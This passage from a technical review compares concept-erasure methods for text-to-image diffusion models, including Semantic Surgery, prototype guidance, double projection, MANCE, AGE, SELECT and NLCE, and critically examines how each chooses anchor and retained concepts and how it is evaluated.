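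It also did well with 100 artists' styles. The CLIP score for erased artists fell from 29.63 to 20.75, while the score for retained artists barely changed, from 28.90 to 28.84. CLIP scores are questionable evidence for a method that subtracts CLIP vectors, but the method's scores on 30,000 ordinary captions were also identical to the unedited model's, as we would expect if hardly any of those captions triggered a subtraction.

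Adversarial prompts, written to bring erased content back, rarely got past the detector. Of the 380 tested, four succeeded against Semantic Surgery and 15 against MACE.

But most of these tests measure the detector more than the subtraction. The pictures of retained concepts come from prompts that don't mention the target, so the method normally leaves those prompts unchanged. A simpler method could use the same cosine to detect the target and then discard the whole prompt. It would remove the target just as thoroughly and score about as well on retained concepts, but when erasing dogs it would also lose the beach from "a dog on a beach". A fair test of the linear assumption would use prompts that combine the target with other concepts and measure whether those concepts still appear in the pictures. Xiong and colleagues' main evidence on this is a set of example pictures.

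Some concepts also reappear in the picture when the text no longer contains them. Xiong and colleagues give the example of "road", which can lead the U-Net to draw trees. As an optional fix, they run a detector on the finished picture. If it finds the target concept, they add that concept to the list to subtract and generate the picture again.

On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, the unedited model's output contained 751 exposed body parts, as counted by a program called NudeNet. Semantic Surgery reduced the count to 47 using text alone, slightly fewer than the 55 left by the best rival method, and to one when it also used the image check. The image check relied on NudeNet too, so the method could correct precisely the pictures that would have raised its count, which makes 47 the fairer measure of what subtraction achieves.

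The image check can itself cause damage. When Xiong and colleagues erased "automobile", the average for the other nine classes fell from 87.56% to 79.78%, the worst result of any method they tested. That is equivalent to a 70-point fall in a single class. They report that the detector sometimes misclassified trucks as automobiles. Erasing "cat" left the average for the other nine classes, which include "dog", unchanged at 86.00%, so the neighbour problem in the two-dimensional example does not always occur.

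### One direction or several?

A single direction may work better for "cat" than for "violence", which covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that methods using one signal remove only part of such a broad concept.

Projecting out a single average direction can leave most of a concept in place when the concept has several distinct forms. Suppose that each of $m$ forms has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The average direction then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt m$ with each form, and projecting it out leaves each form with a length of $\sqrt{1-1/m}$, which is 0.82 for three forms and 0.97 for 16.

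Cai and colleagues use generated pictures to find the separate forms of a broad concept. For each concept, they write 400 prompts that include it and 400 matching prompts without it, and generate four pictures from each prompt. They take the differences between the CLIP image embeddings of the two versions, group these into 16 clusters and call the centre of each cluster a prototype. For each prototype, they then adjust a set of artificial token vectors until their pooled text embedding points in the same direction as the prototype. The adjusted vectors can be used as a prompt in place of words.

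When a user enters a prompt, the method finds the prototype whose pooled embedding has the highest cosine with the prompt's. If the cosine is above a threshold, the method subtracts that prototype's influence at every denoising step:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+a\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]-b\,[\epsilon(p)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

Here $c$ is the user's prompt, $p$ is the chosen prototype, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two influences. The method subtracts among the U-Net's noise predictions, so it changes neither the model's weights nor the prompt's conditioning sequence. It uses pooled embeddings only to create and choose prototypes.

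Across seven categories of inappropriate content, an image classifier flagged 35.6% of the unedited model's pictures and 5.2% of those made with the prototypes. The rate was 8.8% with Safree, which steers text embeddings away from an unwanted subspace, and 5.7% with TRCE, which retrains the model. The prototypes did better than TRCE on self-harm (3.8% against 5.0%) but worse on shocking content (10.1% against 8.2%).

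The comparison with other methods doesn't isolate the effect of having several directions, but Cai and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes. For both "sexual" and "shocking", increasing the number from one to 16 reduced the amount of flagged content, which supports their argument, but also made the pictures match their prompts less well. With more prototypes, a prompt is more likely to be close to one of them, so the method may have intervened more often. Comparing one prototype with 16 at the same rate of intervention would separate the two explanations.

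The prototypes also include things that only accompany a concept. Cai and colleagues list the vocabulary tokens closest to each prototype. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" concern graffiti. Some for "violence" are closest to words such as "stadiums" and "bartender", and some for "harassment" to "smiles" and "laughter". Steering away from these prototypes could affect harmless pictures of football matches or happy people, and the overall quality scores are too coarse to show whether it does.

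One or two prototypes were enough for narrower concepts, and Cai and colleagues used one for each artist's style. Their method changed pictures of other concepts by 0.18 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between pictures, while all five rival methods changed them by at least 0.33. But four of the rivals also changed pictures in the erased style more than their method did.

### Why an exact projection can still cause damage

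Projection can also protect concepts. Zhang and colleagues' double-projection method edits the model's weights, as UCE does, but it allows no change along the directions that the preserved concepts occupy. Their first projection chooses an anchor among safe concepts. The second splits the target's vector $c$ into a part that lies within the space of the preserved vectors and a remainder $c_\perp$ at right angles to it. For one target with anchor $c^*$, the change to a weight matrix $W_0$ is

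$$\Delta W=W_0(c^*-c)\,\frac{c_\perp^{\top}}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

For any preserved vector $p$, $c_\perp^{\top}p=0$, so the matrix treats it exactly as before. For the target, $c_\perp^{\top}c=\|c_\perp\|^2$, so it receives the anchor's output in full. (With a long list of preserved concepts, the method may protect only their main directions, and the guarantee becomes approximate.)

The guarantee doesn't cover concepts missing from the list, and protecting a close neighbour of the target can make the edit change them more. Suppose "dog" is the target, "cat" is the only preserved concept, and their embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of 0.912. The part of "dog" perpendicular to "cat" has a length of 0.41, and the whole edit has to act through that part. An unlisted concept with a component of only 0.1 in that direction moves 0.1/0.41, or 24%, as much as the target.

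Even concepts listed for preservation change somewhat in practice, and Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. CLIP adds a position vector to each token, so a word's vector depends on where it appears in the prompt. CLIP's attention layers also mix in information from other words, so the vector for "church" in "an image of church" differs from the vector for "church" alone. The U-Net therefore receives a slightly different vector from the one the edit preserves.

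They argue that their method avoids this problem because it edits the token embeddings before CLIP adds positions and context. As support, they cite results on FLUX, where their method changed pictures of preserved concepts by 0.058 on LPIPS, about half of UCE's 0.118. The remaining change may come from words in the prompt that aren't on the preserved list.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the vector a method edits may not correspond to the concept it is meant to erase. UCE's published code uses only the last token of the target's name. For "golf ball", it replaced "ball" with "sphere", and the model still drew golf balls, apparently because it treated the result as "golf sphere". An image classifier still recognised 12% of the pictures. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every token, the figure fell to 2%. The average loss on other concepts also fell, from 20.8 to 16.2 points, still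 far above the 3.3 points lost with double projection.

### Staying where natural embeddings lie

Subtracting a vector can also produce an embedding unlike that of any real prompt. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose that natural embeddings lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. They predict that, for the same effect on the target concept, edits along this surface damage other information less than edits that leave it.

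Their method therefore computes a direction at each embedding instead of using one fixed direction for the concept. It trains a small neural network to detect the concept and finds the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. It then finds the nearest natural embeddings and the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the edit that lies along those directions. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. After 60 steps, during which the detector is retrained several times, a newly trained network should no longer detect the concept.

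Avitan and colleagues tested this on pooled CLIP image embeddings of celebrity photographs, using 40 attributes such as "Male" and "Heavy Makeup". For each attribute, they measured how much erasing it lowered accuracy on the five others most correlated with it. The full version of the method could erase 19 of the 40 attributes while lowering average accuracy on those five by no more than one percentage point. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, could erase two. When a drop of up to three points was allowed, the full method could erase 34 attributes and Obliviator 15.

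These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Avitan and colleagues chose the best step for each attribute using the same 300 test photographs they reported results on. The test also used no text embeddings or image generator, so it doesn't show that the method would remove a concept from Stable Diffusion's pictures.

Avitan and colleagues' clearest comparison with unconstrained edits comes from language models. They erased information about gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from the internal vectors of 13 models, giving 39 combinations of model and concept. With up to five points of damage allowed, the full method stayed within the limit on 38 combinations and left the new detector no better than guessing on average. Without the surface constraint, it stayed within the limit on 32 and left the detector 10 points better than guessing.

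That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of following the surface. The unconstrained version also dropped the limit on each embedding's step size and used one multiplier, 29.31, for all of them. This is the average multiplier from the full method, where a high value usually means an embedding has only a tiny component to remove. For example, with a maximum step of 0.5, components of 0.01 and 1 get multipliers of 50 and 0.5. Applying their average, about 25, to both would move the second embedding about 50 times too far. If the unconstrained version kept the same update rule, some of its damage came from the size of its steps rather than their direction.

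Semantic Surgery probably moves embeddings off the surface. Its thresholds are negative, between −0.06 and −0.30, so it sometimes subtracts a direction from a prompt whose cosine with that direction is already below zero. This always makes the embedding longer. With a threshold of −0.12, a cosine of −0.10 and a direction as long as the embedding, the length grows by about 30%. CLIP's text encoder normally gives its token vectors similar lengths, so few real prompts would produce vectors this long. The erased objects, styles and faces still disappeared, but nobody measured how much of the rest of those prompts was preserved.

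## What works better than CLIP text distance for choosing anchors and retained concepts?

The best anchors tend to be close to the target but clearly different from it, such as another breed of dog when the target is a breed of dog. CLIP text distance can narrow a vocabulary to plausible candidates, but it can't reliably distinguish synonyms of the target from other members of the same category. Methods that do better use something else to make that distinction, such as a vocabulary with few synonyms, a language model or the generator's own output. Each makes its own mistakes, and the experiments rarely compare them directly with CLIP distance.

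### Seven anchors for one target

Bui and colleagues took one concept from each of NetFive's five groups and erased it with each of seven anchors: a synonym, two related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

The synonym changed the other concepts least, but it also removed the target least. The unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the related concepts preserved the most, for example when "Clumber spaniel" replaced "English springer", or "moving van" replaced "garbage truck". The pattern was the same in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

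Broader categories worked less well as anchors than their popularity suggests. Replacing "English springer" with "dog" still harmed the other breeds, although Bui and colleagues had given this replacement as an example of a gentle edit. Broader categories also erased targets slightly less effectively. Bui and colleagues support this with detection figures of 83%, 91% and 78% for three targets. These are probably falls in detection, because detection rates that high would mean the erasure had failed.

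Bui and colleagues picked the related concepts from an image classifier's guesses, so the result is about things that look alike, whatever their CLIP distance. The related anchors may also have had an advantage. The usual objective includes a term that trains the model to leave the anchor unchanged. If the test used that term, it directly protected "Clumber spaniel", which was also one of the four neighbours to preserve.

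### Siblings and look-alikes

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who developed double projection, ran a similar test on ten targets, including "cat", "Pikachu" and "Eiffel Tower". They kept the erasure method and its settings fixed and compared five types of anchor. They prefer sibling exclusive concepts, which share the target's parent category but rule out its defining attributes, such as "raccoon" for "cat", since nothing can be both.

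The table shows how much each type lowered the model's response to the target and to other concepts. The last column is a new calculation from those figures.

| Anchor type | Examples for "cat" | Fall for target | Fall for neighbours | Fall for wider pool | Neighbour damage per 10 points of target suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | kitten, house cat | 4.23% | 1.38% | 0.85% | 3.3 |
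| Look-alike | tiger, lynx | 10.08% | 1.98% | 1.25% | 2.0 |
| Generic or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.92% | 2.56% | 1.47% | 2.0 |
| Sibling | raccoon, giraffe | 15.52% | 2.29% | 1.27% | 1.5 |
| Distant | chair, airplane | 25.29% | 4.54% | 2.52% | 1.8 |

Sibling anchors suppressed the target more than the generic anchors did and caused less damage, on every measure. Distant anchors suppressed it most, but did about twice as much damage as siblings. If weakening an edit reduced suppression and damage in proportion, a distant anchor weakened to the siblings' level of suppression would still harm neighbours about a fifth more than siblings do.

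The response is probably a CLIP score, which never gets near zero, so a fall of 15% may be larger than it looks. When SELECT erased "dog" in a later experiment, the CLIP score for dog prompts fell by 16%, from 27.06 to 22.81, while the share of pictures that CLIP classified as dogs fell from 100% to 3%.

Both studies found that synonyms make poor anchors, but they differ on how close the best anchor should be. Bui and colleagues did best with another spaniel, which would probably count as a look-alike in the *SELECT* test. The siblings in that test can be more distant, such as a giraffe as a replacement for a cat. The two types are also not clearly separated. The *SELECT* test lists "dachshund" as a look-alike of "corgi", yet the finished method chose "dachshund" as its sibling anchor for "corgi".

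Zhang and colleagues also argue that no single anchor suits every concept, because some concepts are more sensitive to the choice than others. They replaced one of the original model's 16 cross-attention layers at a time with its edited version and measured how widely the erasure's effect was spread across the layers. Within each category, concepts with a more widely spread effect kept more of their original response after erasure, with correlations of about 0.4.

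Their comparison between categories is less reliable, because the categories appear to have been scored with different measures. The published averages imply an original response of about 0.29 for objects, 0.30 for styles and 0.95 for celebrities. The first two values look like CLIP scores and the last like a face recogniser's success rate, which can fall to zero. The choice of measure may therefore explain much of why celebrities appear far easier to erase, with only 7% of the response left, against 81% for objects and 86% for styles.

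### Letting training choose the anchor

Bui and colleagues turned their findings into a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which looks for a new anchor throughout training. For a target $c$ and a candidate anchor $a$, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\max_{a}\;\Big[\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(a)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(a)-\epsilon_{\theta}(a)\|^2\Big]$$

At each step, the method moves towards the anchor with the largest loss, then changes the model to reduce that loss. The left-hand term compares the edited model's response to the target with the original model's response to the anchor. A synonym already produces much the same picture as the target, so this term is small for synonyms, and maximising it steers the search away from them. The right-hand term is large for concepts that the edit has changed a lot, and these are usually neighbours of the target.

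Combining the two terms doesn't guarantee a sensible compromise. Before training starts, the edited and original models are identical, so the right-hand term is zero for every candidate. The left-hand term alone then determines the choice, and the search picks whatever differs most from the target. Later in training, a search for a replacement for "church" could still pick "teapot". With $\lambda=1$, it would do so if the two terms were 0.1 and 0.3 for "chapel", 0.6 and 0.3 for "monastery", and 1.0 and 0 for "teapot".

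AGE avoids this partly by using CLIP to limit its search to the 100 concepts whose text embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target's, which saves computation. Its good results therefore suggest that CLIP distance works well as a rough filter when a second step makes the final choice based on the images the model would generate.

The anchor can also be a weighted mixture of those 100 embeddings, so the search can follow a gradient instead of trying each word. But mixtures don't always produce intermediate pictures. When Bui and colleagues shifted the mixture from "English springer" towards "church", the pictures changed gradually, but when they shifted it towards "Border collie", a much closer concept, the pictures switched abruptly at around the halfway point.

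In the main test, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten ImageNet classes at once and repeated this with four different selections. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which ResNet-50 ranked the right class in its top five. Concept Ablation is the method from Kumari and colleagues that turned Grumpy Cat into an ordinary cat.

| Method | Erased classes | Their synonyms | Other classes | Their synonyms |
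|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 97.6 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| ESD | 11.1 | 18.4 | 56.1 | 62.8 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.8 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 3.2 | 32.6 | 66.5 | 80.3 |
| MACE | 2.4 | 15.3 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| AGE | 4.3 | 37.7 | 95.6 | 90.0 |

AGE preserves other classes far better than the other methods do, but it also leaves more synonyms intact than any of them. Its objective includes no list of synonyms to erase, and a close anchor keeps the edit small. A good anchor can therefore reduce over-erasure without solving under-erasure. The ten classes, which include a fish, a church, a golf ball and a parachute, are also easy to preserve because erasing one puts few of the others at risk.

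### The vocabulary matters more than the filter

Bui and colleagues also ran AGE with four vocabularies, the closest these studies come to directly testing CLIP distance against a language model. The vocabularies were the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the 3,000 most common English words from an Oxford list, the 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, and a ChatGPT list of 100 similar but distinct things for each target. The CLIP filter reduced the first three to the 100 nearest candidates but removed nothing from the ChatGPT list, which already had 100 entries.

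| Source of candidate anchors | Erased classes still recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 6.5 | 94.4 |
| Oxford words | 12.3 | 85.4 |
| CLIP tokens | 15.0 | 87.6 |
| ChatGPT list | 58.2 | 96.5 |

ChatGPT's list preserved the most and erased by far the least. The prompt had asked for things that resemble the target, and ChatGPT supplied near-synonyms. For "church", the search selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". The five-guess measure exaggerates the failure, because a picture of a chapel will often have "church" among its five best labels. Counting only its first guess, the classifier still recognized the erased classes in 16.4% of pictures with the ChatGPT list and 2.9% with the ImageNet list.

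ImageNet beat both the Oxford words and CLIP's tokens on both measures, although all three went through the same CLIP filter and search. Its creators meant its classes to be distinct, so a near neighbour on the list is usually a sibling. CLIP's tokens include many meaningless fragments. ImageNet may also have had an unfair advantage, because it contains the classes whose preservation the test measures, and AGE protects the concepts it uses as anchors.

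That advantage shrank when Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive concepts together. AGE with ImageNet left 34.4% of the target pictures recognisable, compared with 21.7% for plain ESD, but it preserved 88.0% of similar concepts, compared with ESD's 61.2%. With the Oxford words, AGE did only slightly better than ESD, leaving 19.8% of target pictures recognisable and preserving 65.6% of similar concepts. With a short hand-made list of general words such as "dog", "car" and "instrument", the figures were 31.4% recognisable and 91.1% preserved. General words did very well here, although they made mediocre anchors in the seven-anchor test.

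For artists' styles, the ranking changed again. Using the ChatGPT list erased the targeted artists about as well as using the Oxford words, with CLIP scores of 22.44 and 22.03, and preserved the other artists better, with scores of 30.45 and 29.97. Bui and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for styles similar to one artist and for words associated with painting, and these terms rarely reproduce a particular artist's style. The wording of the request may therefore matter as much as using a language model instead of CLIP.

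### Language-model lists and the Joker

Xue and colleagues use language-model lists for a different purpose. Their method, CRCE, has no anchor in the usual sense, but it prompts a language model separately for expressions to erase and concepts to protect. The model therefore has to separate terms that refer to the target from those that merely resemble it, which CLIP distance does not do.

For objects, a list helps most with the expressions it contains. The edited model still drew 12.81% of the coreferential concepts recognisably when they were on the training list, and 26.31% when they were not. The gap was smaller for retained concepts, at 85.20% for listed ones and 79.56% for unlisted ones. For celebrities, held-out expressions did no worse than listed ones. Phrases missing from the language model's list are therefore a weakness for everyday objects, which people can describe in many ways.

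Drawing new list entries at each training step also helped with objects. Xue and colleagues tested CRCE-Fixed, which uses one unchanging list instead. On objects, it did worse than CRCE at both erasing and retaining, leaving 32.21% of the held-out coreferential concepts and keeping 72.39% of the retained ones. For fictional characters, though, it left fewer coreferential concepts than CRCE, 4.26% against 7.46%.

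The certainty weights matter more than the comparison with CRCE-Sphere suggested. With equal weights, CRCE was only about four points better on held-out coreferential objects than plain ESD-x, which uses no lists, so the weights account for most of the full method's lead. Xue and colleagues report that random weights also hurt performance, so the language model's confidence seems to be informative.

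When CRCE erased the Joker, the generator also lost Batman. The language model had correctly listed "Gotham City antagonist" as a phrase that refers to the Joker, so checking its meaning would not have caught the error. The damage depends on what the generator associates with the phrase, which the list doesn't capture.

Checking which pictures the unedited model generates for a phrase before erasing it could prevent some of these errors. Bui and colleagues used a similar check to collect synonyms for their tests. They took suggestions from ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image searches, generated pictures from each suggestion, and kept the suggestions for which ResNet-50 ranked the target among its top five guesses in more than half of the pictures. A phrase that mostly produces Batman would fail a similar test for the Joker.

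Such a test would also shorten many of the lists in CRCE. Given the training expressions, unedited Stable Diffusion drew the right subject in only 37.46% of the pictures for fictional characters and 17.12% of those for celebrities. Erasing a phrase that doesn't produce the target has little benefit and still risks harming something else.

But an image test can also mistake a sibling concept for a synonym. "Welsh springer spaniel" passed as a synonym for "English springer", which was among the five best guesses for 72.5% of the Welsh springer pictures but the first guess for only 2.5%. The Welsh springer is a separate breed, and someone erasing the English one might want to keep it. A stricter test based on the first guess wouldn't always help, because ResNet-50's first guess was "cassette player" for only 5.4% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from that name.

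### SELECT's two filters

SELECT also gets suggestions from a language model, DeepSeek, but then chooses among them using two scores, neither of which comes from CLIP. Its prompt requests siblings and forbids synonyms, broader categories and subtypes.

The contextual activation score measures how strongly a candidate brings to mind the same things as the target. For "blood", these things include "red", "wound" and "stain". BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, receives sentences such as "blood often appears with ..." and gives a probability for each associated word. If $S(x)$ is the average probability when the sentence is about $x$, the score for candidate $a$ and target $c$ is

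$$U(a,c)=\frac{S(a)}{S(c)}$$

SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, on the reasoning that an anchor that shares the target's associations could let the target return. The score compares associations, so SELECT may also reject a good sibling concept, such as wolf when the target is dog, because both suggest fur and teeth.

The coherence score checks whether the candidate fits into prompts written for the target. It uses perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable:

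$$\text{CoS}(a,c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{\text{PPL}(p)}{\text{PPL}(p\text{ with }a\text{ in place of }c)}$$

If "a corgi in the park" has a perplexity of 50, "a dachshund in the park" 55 and "an excavator in the park" 100, the dachshund scores 0.91 and the excavator 0.50. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the anchor, and the next few become retained concepts. Perplexity tends to be lower for common words, so this score may favour them. SELECT chose "dog" and "cat" as anchors for each other.

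These steps take little computation because they all happen before the erasure and require no pictures. The results with SPEED, a closed-form erasure method, look very good. The table shows the percentage of pictures that CLIP classified correctly, averaged over nine targets.

| Anchor | Target | Synonyms | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.94 | 49.48 | 91.36 | 94.56 |
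| "Ground" | 35.61 | 44.07 | 91.62 | 94.64 |
| SELECT | 0.50 | 7.63 | 92.53 | 96.98 |

SELECT's advantage is almost entirely in erasure, but it changes the list of retained concepts as well as the anchor. With "cat" as the target, SELECT protected "raccoon", "lion", "tiger", "bear" and "wolf", while the other two versions protected "piano", "keyboard", "toaster", "microphone" and "projector". Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the neighbours they tested were different from those they had protected.

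The celebrity and artist experiments used the same 100 retained concepts with both anchors, which isolates the effect of the anchor. Celebrity figures are face-recognition rates in per cent, and style figures are CLIP scores.

| Test | Erased concepts, general anchor | Erased concepts, SELECT anchor | Retained concepts, general anchor | Retained concepts, SELECT anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, SPEED | 24.2 | 12.7 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
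| Celebrities, MACE | 2.49 | 1.57 | 79.02 | 76.88 |
| Styles, SPEED | 26.93 | 25.7 | 28.63 | 27.80 |
| Styles, MACE | 22.47 | 21.82 | 28.2 | 28.06 |

In all four comparisons, SELECT's anchor erased more and preserved slightly less, as we would expect from a stronger edit. There is no sign that siblings protect other concepts better than "a person" or "art" does. For celebrities under MACE, the combined score was lower with SELECT (86.33 against 87.30).

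The anchors in these tests also seem less carefully chosen than promised. The actor Lupita Nyong'o is the anchor for more than ten of the 100 erased celebrities. The erased artists and their anchors are both listed almost alphabetically, with the anchors running from "Academic Art" to "Vorticism". If the two lists match item by item, the method can hardly have chosen each style to suit its artist. Using a real person as an anchor also raises an ethical problem, because it trains the model to generate that person's face when asked for someone else's.

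SELECT therefore shows that a language model and text statistics can find effective anchors without CLIP distance. It doesn't show that these anchors are better than ones chosen by CLIP distance, because it never compares the two within the same erasure method. Zhang and colleagues do show images made with AGE, but AGE also trains the model differently.

### Mining neighbours from a large vocabulary

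The method in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, called NLCE, starts with text similarity and adds filters. It compares the target with a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia article titles, and keeps those with the highest cosine similarity in a pretrained embedding model. It then removes abstract terms, using a language model trained to rate concreteness, and obscure terms, using a minimum number of Wikipedia page views. Finally, it ranks the remaining terms by their visual CLIP similarity to the target.

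The popularity filter would discard terms that CLIP may have seen too rarely to embed reliably, such as "dhole". But none of the filters removes synonyms. "Puppy" is concrete, popular and visually similar to "dog", so it could pass every step and be included among the neighbours to preserve.

That would matter a great deal because of how NLCE uses its neighbours. It builds an operator from $P_F$, which projects onto the target's directions, and $P_N$, which projects onto the neighbours':

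$$P=(I-\beta P_F)+\gamma\,P_N P_F$$

The part in brackets removes the target. The last term adds back the part of what was removed that the neighbours share. Suppose one target and one neighbour both have length 1, their cosine is 0.9, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. Removing the target alone leaves the neighbour with a cosine of only 0.44 to its original direction. With the last term, the cosine rises to 0.93. But the same term turns the target into 0.9 times the neighbour, so the neighbour becomes an anchor as well as a retained concept. If the neighbour were a synonym of the target, the operator would restore the concept it had removed.

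NLCE did well on dog breeds, where neighbours are especially close. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a breed classifier recognised after each method erased one breed. GLoCE confines its edits to the part of the image where the target appears.

| Method | Bluetick, erased | Other breeds | Chesapeake Bay retriever, erased | Other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0 | 45.63 | 0 | 42.58 |
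| RECE | 0 | 73.33 | 0 | 61.46 |
| GLoCE | 28 | 73.59 | 84 | 74.49 |
| NLCE | 0 | 75.91 | 16 | 79.13 |

When NLCE erased ten breeds at once, 26.8% of the target pictures and 91.9% of the others remained recognisable. Surprisingly, this did less harm than erasing one breed, probably because with several targets NLCE first checks which of them the prompt mentions and applies only the matching operators. Prompts for other breeds then pass through mostly unchanged, so the 91.9% partly reflects good detection rather than well-chosen neighbours.

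NLCE also has two later stages, which find leftover traces of the target in the image and delete them. The ablation adds these stages one at a time but doesn't vary the neighbour mining, so it can't separate the effect of the visual ranking from that of the filters, or show whether the nearest terms by text cosine would have done as well. The whole process, including the neighbour search, took 530 seconds for ten concepts on one A100 graphics processor. SPM, the slowest method that requires training, took 6,951 seconds.

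### Hyperbolic embeddings

Hyperbolic space, which is curved, might represent categories and their members more naturally. Its room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, just as the number of entries in a tree of categories grows with depth. If every category has three subcategories, the tenth level has 59,049 entries. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 on a flat plane and about 69,000 in the hyperbolic plane, which is enough to give each entry a unit of space.

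The advantage is less clear for CLIP, because a flat space with 768 dimensions already has plenty of room. Hyperbolic distance is also symmetric, like cosine, so it can't show which of two concepts includes the other. That requires a rule about position, such as placing general concepts near the centre and their members further out in the same direction. The exterior angle that Alper and Averbuch-Elor calculated in ordinary CLIP uses a similar idea, with the empty text as the centre.

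Better hierarchies could help list which kinds of a concept to erase and which siblings to keep. But removing a concept from an image-text model, whether hyperbolic or flat, only stops that model from matching the concept's pictures with their captions. It doesn't change what a separate image generator draws. Stable Diffusion's U-Net was trained on CLIP's vectors, so it would need further training to use hyperbolic ones instead.
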